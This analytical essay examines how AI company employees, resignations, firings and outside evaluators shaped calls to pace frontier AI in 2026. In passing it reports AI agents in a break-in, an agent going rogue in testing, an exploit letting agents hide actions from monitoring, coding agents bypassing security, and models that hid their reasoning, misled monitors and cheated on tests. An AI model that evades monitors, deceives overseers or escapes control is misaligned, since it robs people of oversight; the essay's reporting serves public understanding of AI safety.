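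Altman and Musk agreed with him that day, according to James's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman Agree With Anthropic Boss* (2026). Altman promised that OpenAI would also expand access for third-party evaluators. Hassabis joined them within 48 hours, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*.

Amodei responded to Coxon that weekend in an interview with CNN's Anderson Cooper. "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," he said, as quoted in Mint's *'World has to work together...'*. He added that Coxon had called Anthropic the most responsible company and was criticising the whole industry for moving too fast. That is a generous reading of Coxon's thread, which said that neither company was acting responsibly. Coxon credited Anthropic's staff with understanding the danger but criticised them for racing anyway.

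Cooper also asked Amodei for a probability, but he declined to give one because he thought it made the outcome sound like "a roll of the dice". According to IBTimes Australia's *(VIDEO) Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*, he said the risk was very low if people made the right choices and could be higher than Hubinger's figure if they did not. That answer is reasonable, but a year earlier, when his company was not yet about to go public, he had put the chance of AI going very badly at 25%.

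Coxon wanted people to consider a temporary ban on improving models, while Amodei wanted to keep improving them, but more slowly. Amodei also wanted democracies to keep as large a lead over autocracies as possible, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. Letting outsiders watch a company's training process is a real concession if the company goes through with it, so the blogger paddo was too harsh in concluding that agreeing with Coxon "cost nothing and changed nothing". But Amodei still believed that a careful company should stay in the race, which was the belief Coxon had resigned over.

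By contrast, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was enthusiastic that month, announcing on X that "AGI has arrived" when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. News reports and social media posts also claimed that he called Coxon's warning "outlandish", but paddo looked for a primary source and found none, so the remark is not reliable evidence that he disagreed with the warning.

### What did employees add to the incidents?

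The position on slowing down became firmer over about three months:

| Date | Who | Position |
|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic | The world should have the option to slow or pause |
| 28 July | Staff letter | Governments should help develop tools for pacing |
| 28 July | OpenAI | The world may need to pace AI at some point |
| 6 September | Pachocki | Expects and hopes for voluntary slowdowns |
| 8 September | Coxon | A temporary ban on improving models may be necessary |
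| 12 September | Amodei | The industry must slow down |
| 12 September | Altman | Agrees, and promises access for evaluators |

OpenAI's chief scientist had moved from wanting the option of a slowdown to wanting a slowdown before Coxon posted, so Coxon cannot have started that change. He is also unlikely to have prompted Amodei's essay, which is about 3,800 words long and commits Anthropic to an arrangement that must have taken some planning. Amodei had already asked at Davos in January for regulation to slow the leading companies. Coxon may have affected when the essay appeared, and he certainly brought it more readers.

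The break-in could have influenced employees and executives at the same time. NPR reported that it contributed to Coxon's resignation, and Amodei named it as one of his two reasons. If one event alarms both a researcher and his chief executive, they will start to sound alike even if neither listens to the other. This is the main reason it is hard to credit employees with the change.

But OpenAI had already disclosed the break-in by 28 July, when it described pacing as something for the future. People learned more about the break-in after that. On 26 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, published their investigation, using internal records that OpenAI had let them examine. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI employee, was their technical contact at the company, and his colleague Mikita Balesni said he had also worked on investigating the attack.

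Amodei linked to METR's report when he described the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective". Information had passed from OpenAI's systems, through its staff and outside investigators, to the head of a rival company, who used it to argue for a slowdown. Employees helped outsiders understand the incident, so in this case the incident and the employees should not be treated as rival explanations. Amodei might have reached the same view without the report, but he would have had less evidence to show his readers.

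In August Senator Bernie Sanders cited the employees' July letter when he wrote to Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, demanding that they pause. He told them that their own top scientists agreed with him. He called the proposed mechanism "a pause button", which was stronger than what the signatories had requested. Still, a chief executive whose own chief scientist had signed the letter would have found it harder to dismiss Sanders's worry as uninformed.

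Employees had a similar effect on interviews. Cooper based his question to Amodei on Coxon's words and Hubinger's estimate. Amodei was promoting his essay, so he would probably have discussed the danger on television without them, but he would not have had to say whether he agreed with a researcher who had just resigned from his company.

Schulman commented that he signed the letter because it helped to establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. This may also have made it easier for executives to speak. An executive who privately favours a slowdown may hesitate to say so if competitors will treat it as weakness, but that risk was smaller after more than a thousand employees from several companies, including senior researchers, had said it in public. This could explain why Altman so quickly endorsed a competitor's essay, though he may simply have wanted to match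 Anthropic's offer.

The number of employees who spoke out at a company is a poor guide to whether its leader backed a slowdown. Mowshowitz found Musk's company conspicuously missing from the letter, yet Musk endorsed Amodei's position on the first day. Google DeepMind's staff signed at a fifth of the rate of Anthropic's, and Hassabis also agreed with Amodei. This may be because what staff said at one company influenced the others.

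Nolan reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some training partly in response to the growing concern that produced the July letter. If so, employees affected what the companies did as well as what they said. This is plausible, but both companies were also investigating hacks by their own models, which would have been enough reason to pause.

### Share offerings and the charge of marketing

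Anthropic filed confidentially for an initial public offering in June, and by September it was reportedly hoping to list its shares as early as mid-October at a valuation approaching $2 trillion. OpenAI was preparing its own offering at a valuation of more than $1 trillion. Critics saw the warnings as a way to help sell the shares. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, called existential risk Anthropic's "marketing department" and thought that slowing frontier AI development would protect the leading companies from competition.

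Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", so by his own account the leading developers would keep their position. According to The New Indian Express, Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" within days of the essay and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The newspaper answered by citing the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries usually get regulation for their own benefit.

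However, the financial motive could have pushed executives in either direction. When Altman wrote cheerful essays in 2024, OpenAI's need for investors seemed a good explanation for his silence about danger. If the same need explains alarming statements in 2026, it does not help predict what an executive will say. It might better explain what the executives proposed than why they gave warnings at all. Both chief executives supported a slowdown that would apply to their competitors, and neither promised to stop training.

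The charge fits the employees less well. Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still had equity in OpenAI, but he had just told millions of people that OpenAI was irresponsible. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive quoting him 18 minutes before his first post, which shows that he had planned his publicity, but not that he was selling anything.

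Hubinger's and Marks's statements are even harder to explain as marketing. A company about to ask the public for money would not normally want its head of alignment science to announce that it had no plan for controlling its most ambitious product. According to paddo, Anthropic's official reply to Coxon was that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. That was a much more conventional message for investors, and it came in the same week that Anthropic's chief executive agreed with the man who had resigned.

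## What happened to internal critics after September 2026?

On 12 September 2026 Altman agreed that AI companies needed to pace the frontier, and he promised outside evaluators more access to OpenAI. On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety staff. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Wang says she coined the word "pacing". The firings suggest that people like them had not gained influence, despite Altman's new language.

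### What the three wanted OpenAI to preserve

The three had pressed OpenAI about monitorability, or how well people can detect what a model is doing. The company's reasoning models, introduced in late 2024, write out a chain of thought before they answer, which people can read to check on them. OpenAI's researchers relied on the chain of thought to investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to a late-October Wall Street Journal reconstruction that Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

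Balesni and Korbak led a 2025 paper on the subject before they joined OpenAI. They argued that companies should preserve this "rare glimpse" into how AI agents make decisions. Their co-authors included Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

A model designed to do more of its reasoning internally may solve harder problems while writing down fewer of the steps, so a company can lose the chain of thought without intending to hide anything. Staff at AI companies were discussing such designs in the summer of 2026. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid them, and Balesni posted a link to it in an internal OpenAI channel whose two dozen members included Pachocki. By August Balesni and several colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and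 that he sent Greenblatt a copy without company secrets after OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it.

Korbak argued internally that METR would not get enough access to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry and assigned Korbak to work with METR on it. In August, the critics had not got everything they wanted, but they could still reach a director, and the company trusted them to deal with outsiders.

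### The leak inquiry

On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but made its reasoning less visible. Pachocki called the report "confused", but he too worried about a race to build models that nobody could monitor. On 9 September the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) published a letter asking OpenAI how "opaque recurrence" and "recurrent depth" would affect oversight. Both terms describe designs in which a model repeats internal computations before it writes anything. Blumenthal wrote that OpenAI had already acknowledged that Astra would be harder to monitor and more likely to try to evade monitoring.

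OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak within weeks. Its security staff called in Balesni, Korbak and Wang, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see messages to him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of the three had set those messages to disappear. A week later OpenAI summoned all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. on the same day and fired them. Greenblatt told the Journal that he was not the source and never shares confidential information with reporters.

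The leak concerned the subject the three had been raising inside the company. An investigator looking for the source would naturally start with people who had discussed opaque models with outsiders, so even an honest inquiry could have focused on OpenAI's most active critics. A manager who wanted them gone would also have had a good opportunity.

### What the two sides accept and dispute

Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. The Indian Express (2026) reported him as saying that nobody gave him details or put anything in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor what agents think.

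Balesni said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property. He denied leaking any. He believed OpenAI fired the three researchers for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

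Both men later told the Journal that OpenAI's leaders had also cited their disappearing messages. Korbak had written on 8 October that he received no other reason. The discrepancy is small because METR had hired Greenblatt as a contractor for the Hugging Face investigation, which arguably made Korbak's messages to him part of how Korbak communicated with METR.

Wang, a programme manager on the safety team, said OpenAI gave her a different explanation, accusing her of repeatedly accessing an executive's email. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), the company had given her that access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked. Wang told the Journal that she opened one sensitive email by mistake in September and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman then said the company had no problem with the access itself,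 which leaves it unclear what OpenAI thinks Wang did wrong.

OpenAI's own explanation is broader and vaguer, and the company has published no evidence for it. On 1 October it said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. On 9 October its research leaders wrote of a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described. The company told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, and told NPR that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (KJZZ).

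Both sides accept that OpenAI fired the three after an internal investigation, that at least some of them used Signal to talk to Greenblatt, and that Wang could open an executive's inbox. They disagree about whether any secrets left the company and whether the investigation was OpenAI's real reason for firing them or an excuse.

The researchers' suspicion is reasonable because OpenAI gave them different reasons at simultaneous meetings and put none of those reasons in writing. But employers seldom publish evidence against former staff, and the company may be telling the truth about violations it will not describe. The treatment of other critics is more informative. Pachocki had publicly expressed much the same worry about models that nobody can monitor, and hundreds of OpenAI employees had signed the July letter on pacing. OpenAI did not fire them all, so holding these views was not enough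 to get someone fired. Pachocki is too senior to be a perfect comparison, but the three researchers differed from most of the signatories in how closely they worked with outsiders or in what OpenAI says they did with its information. OpenAI likewise said it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 for sharing material outside the company.

### Agreement without standing

The three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee on 8 October. They asked the company to keep working with outside evaluators, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and let its safety researchers talk openly with safety researchers elsewhere. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to limit what auditors could see.

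OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day, agreeing that preserving monitorability required a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI. They said the company was finalising contracts with outside assessors and had never fired anyone for raising concerns. In an internal memo before the letter appeared on X, a research leader had said the company "strongly" agreed with the three researchers' recommendations. Wang wrote, "Let's see how that pans out."

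OpenAI could endorse the letter without conceding anything to the people who wrote it, because its chief scientist already held this view of monitorability. Its leaders also did not promise to avoid opaque designs if competitors adopted them.

Standing inside a company is harder to fake than public agreement. An employee with standing can see how a model works, object to it, and still be there to notice if managers ignore the objection. Balesni, Korbak and Wang lost that standing about a week before OpenAI endorsed their advice, so anyone who judged their influence only by OpenAI's public statements would have thought they were succeeding.

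The dismissals may also have weakened critics who kept their jobs. Korbak told the Journal that his former colleagues were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. His account is second-hand and he is in a dispute with the company, but the effect doesn't depend on OpenAI's motive. If employees see a colleague fired after months of authorised contact with an auditor, and don't know which message was the problem, the safest choice is to avoid contacting auditors at all. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors, which would help even if OpenAI was right to fire him.

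### Robinson's case against trial and error

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned the same week and explained why in The Atlantic. According to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), he wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" and argued that this approach no longer works as AI grows more capable. He cited the company's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing.

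Robinson described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices. But he wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking the care he considers necessary. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where careful planning and several layers of backup keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster.

Altman and Brockman had defended the opposite approach in May 2024, when they answered Jan Leike's resignation by saying that OpenAI needed a tight feedback loop. Robinson objects that some mistakes are too damaging to learn from. The nuclear comparison is weak in one respect, because engineers know the physics of a reactor well enough to predict most of the ways it can fail, and AI developers cannot yet do that for their models. But a second barrier can be useful even when nobody knows how the first will fail. If an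 agent escapes from one test environment, for instance, a second environment around the first may still contain it.

OpenAI replied through Bloomberg that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. That week it shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed its own safety tests. That decision is real evidence of care about releasing models, but the incidents Robinson had in mind happened before release.

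### What METR could see and publish

Outside evaluation continued after the dismissals, despite fears that they would end it. On 15 October Anthropic announced that METR staff had begun to receive "employee-like access" to the company. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It would instead show evaluators much of this material and let them publish their conclusions. A week later METR and Redwood Research published a summary of a pilot they had run inside OpenAI that summer.

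| | METR at Anthropic, announced 15 October | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, 21 July to 11 August |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six | One from each organisation |
| Conditions | Company hardware, office space, internal tools | Company devices that stayed on the premises; escorts on site |
| Publication | Without prior approval | Broad summary of a 61-page report |
| Redactions | Limited categories, including customer data, privileged information and some details of model architecture | Information OpenAI considers sensitive |
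| Freedom to disclose redactions | Yes, in general terms | Not independently |

The details about Anthropic come from CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, and those about OpenAI from The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to bank regulators stationing permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. METR is so far the only evaluator with employee-level access. Others, such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

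The comparison makes Anthropic look somewhat better than it should, because OpenAI's pilot was a short trial that had already produced results. The evaluators found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. They also found a way its coding agents might bypass security restrictions. OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. The pilot ended weeks before the dismissals, so it is not evidence of how OpenAI treated evaluators afterwards.

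OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. One was METR, although it had by then hired Greenblatt, whom OpenAI's investigators reportedly suspected of the leak. Another, the research organisation Transluce, agreed to spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

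Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fell short of Altman's 12 September promise to match Anthropic. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord that leading AI companies had signed, and did not mention Altman's promise. Mowshowitz hoped the agreements were a first step. The letter's milder prediction, that auditors would get much more limited access, was therefore closer to the truth than the fear that the work with METR would end, at least by the standard of Altman's promise.

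Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gave METR full access to the information central to the September leak. Anthropic told its staff not to share model architectures because of the high risk of leaks, and OpenAI had wanted from the start to keep its intellectual property out of view. Evaluators can still test a finished model to see how much of its reasoning it writes down. But Balesni wanted companies to rule out certain designs before building them, and outsiders who can't see the designs will struggle to warn anyone in time.

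### The anonymous warnings of November

On 24 November Axios reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI feared some internal models were too dangerous to release. It had spoken to more than two dozen people, and those who gave the warnings did so anonymously. According to International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, they described internal models that hid how they reached their answers or gave misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. They said it was difficult, and at times impossible, to keep the models under control during tests.

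The sources gave two main reasons. The first was that reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, so a more capable model may learn to cheat on them or get around safety restrictions. The second was the loss of monitorability, which Korbak and Balesni had warned about. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reported that some staff thought the problems could be fixed and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reported that the debate also covered whether to keep future models for internal use only.

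Several sources in TMZ's *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Worried Models Becoming Too Powerful to Ever Release* (2026) also felt that top executives had lost touch with the serious risks, and some employees feared that executives would put profits first. If they were right, the public agreement of September had not settled the argument inside the companies.

It is hard to know how many employees agree with them. Axios described its sources as familiar with the internal debate, so some may not work at either company. Even if all of them do, two dozen people are a tiny share of the staff. Almost 900 people at the same two companies signed the July letter, though it asked for less and was safer to sign. Employees who describe a secret model's faults to a reporter risk dismissal at almost any company, so the sources' anonymity doesn't show that the October dismissals frightened them. Their anonymity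 also prevents outsiders from checking what they saw.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back "even when it costs us". In the reported replies, neither company disputed the description of the models. Anthropic's reply is partly in line with the critics' view, because a model that deceives its monitors can do damage inside the company that built it.

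Politicians responded to the report immediately. Representative Greg Casar of Texas wanted the public to hear directly from the employees. Senator Brian Schatz, who had questioned OpenAI about its compute pledge in 2024, said that delaying action until the next year was "absolutely indefensible". The sources may therefore have gained more influence in Congress than in their own companies.

### Zarkesh's letter to Anthropic

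Shaya Zarkesh left Anthropic around the end of August 2026. He had joined in October 2024 to do reinforcement learning research and later led an internal infrastructure team, so he was not one of the company's safety researchers. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), dated 26 November and updated on 1 December, he wrote that he left partly because he was no longer confident the world was better off for having Anthropic in it.

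He argued that if Anthropic's staff believe their company is more likely than its competitors to do good, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify. He said the company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, later planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. He was disturbed by how strong the case had to be before Anthropic would risk falling behind.

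Zarkesh thought this reasoning also gave Anthropic a motive to distrust its competitors, especially Altman. If OpenAI is less reckless than Anthropic's staff assume, the staff have less reason to race. He feared this distrust would make it hard for Anthropic to support a pacing agreement if that meant losing its lead.

He wrote that Anthropic's staff were surrounded by intelligent, well-meaning people with the same biases, and that he did not see how far he had been rationalising until he left. He did not accuse the company of silencing anyone. OpenAI fired three of its critics, but critics at Anthropic may lose influence by talking themselves out of objecting, because they share the company's reasons for continuing. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks are partial exceptions, since both publicly criticised the industry's position in September and kept working at Anthropic.

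Zarkesh's letter is more persuasive because it praises Anthropic for letting in evaluators, delaying its next major training run and moving many capabilities researchers to safety work. But his claim that Anthropic has on balance made the race worse is hard to test, because nobody knows how fast OpenAI and Google would have moved without it.

### Does pressure from staff work?

Rob Wiblin argued for staff pressure on AI companies in an episode of the podcast run by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers that address major global problems. He said such pressure had achieved a remarkable amount for the modest effort put into it, because many people inside the companies want to do the right thing, and because the companies fear that staff who come to see them as villains will leave and discourage others from joining.

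He told listeners at Anthropic to object to a draft federal AI law that the company had quietly circulated. Under the draft, the government could halt a company's training only if the Commerce Secretary persuaded a federal court in Washington that catastrophe was imminent, and each order would expire after 45 days. The draft would also stop states from requiring safety plans or incident reports, and seemed intended to stop them from halting dangerous models. After heavy criticism online, Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better, and the company promised to rewrite the part that overrides state law.

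This is weak evidence that staff have power. Wiblin described criticism from the public and did not identify an employee whose objection changed the draft. He also complained that Anthropic had promoted the bill in a way that made it hard for insiders to object. The company seemed willing to let states set standards for evaluators but not to let them stop a model, the power he cared about most.

Wiblin's example from OpenAI, the firing of Balesni, Korbak and Wang, if anything counts against his argument. They had pressed the company from inside for months and lost their jobs. OpenAI signed with assessors after their letter became public, but Altman had promised greater access almost four weeks before the letter, so the letter cannot have been the original cause. A better example for Wiblin is OpenAI's retreat from its non-disparagement agreements in May 2024, which came within a week of the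 first press report. However, that concession was also easy to make, since it did not delay any products.

Amodei has given some support to the idea that companies respond to a fear of losing talent. When recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. "Almost without fail," he wrote, those companies then become much more interested in the practice (Sukheja, in *Anthropic CEO says he asks new hires to tell rival companies*). He has an interest in saying so, because the story presents Anthropic as the company others copy, and a company can become interested in a practice without adopting it. His example is also of what Hirschman called exit, rather than voice.

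### What executives were saying by early December

Executives did not soften their language after the October dismissals. In November Pachocki published OpenAI's internal measurements of perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). He proposed that companies use perplexity to compare their models and set shared safety standards. Altman called the post the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while and said he hoped the field could agree on common limits to "help ensure safety and control", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

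Perplexity is an imperfect basis for a limit. It measures only the first stage of training, and Mowshowitz pointed out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same despite being almost three years apart. But OpenAI released information that competitors would value. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement in 2024, thanked the company and noted that it had shared more than Anthropic. Zarkesh called the release an olive branch but acknowledged that a limit based on perplexity might benefit OpenAI competitively.

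On 30 November Amodei published a second essay on pacing, in which he disclosed that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next major model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Dozens of engineers had moved from capabilities to safety, security and related work, and more than 100 other employees were following, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). A few hours later Altman and Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become.

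Amodei wants Congress to turn several of these practices into law. Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it and again before releasing it, submit to audits that cover loss of control, and allow embedded evaluators. He also wants a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research meant to make future models more capable, and Amodei wants the law to make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days.

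The Axios report cannot have prompted the delay. It appeared six days before the essay, but Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus on 26 October, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* pointed out. Employees may have argued for a delay before then, but nobody has shown that they did. Tech Trenches also objected that outsiders cannot verify either the original date or the new one. METR's staff inside Anthropic may be able to verify them, if their access covers training schedules.

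Amodei continued to reject a pause, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thought Amodei's essay was a step in the right direction but wanted companies to pause research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. Some of the employees behind the Axios report also wanted training to stop, but their chief executives had not moved towards that position.
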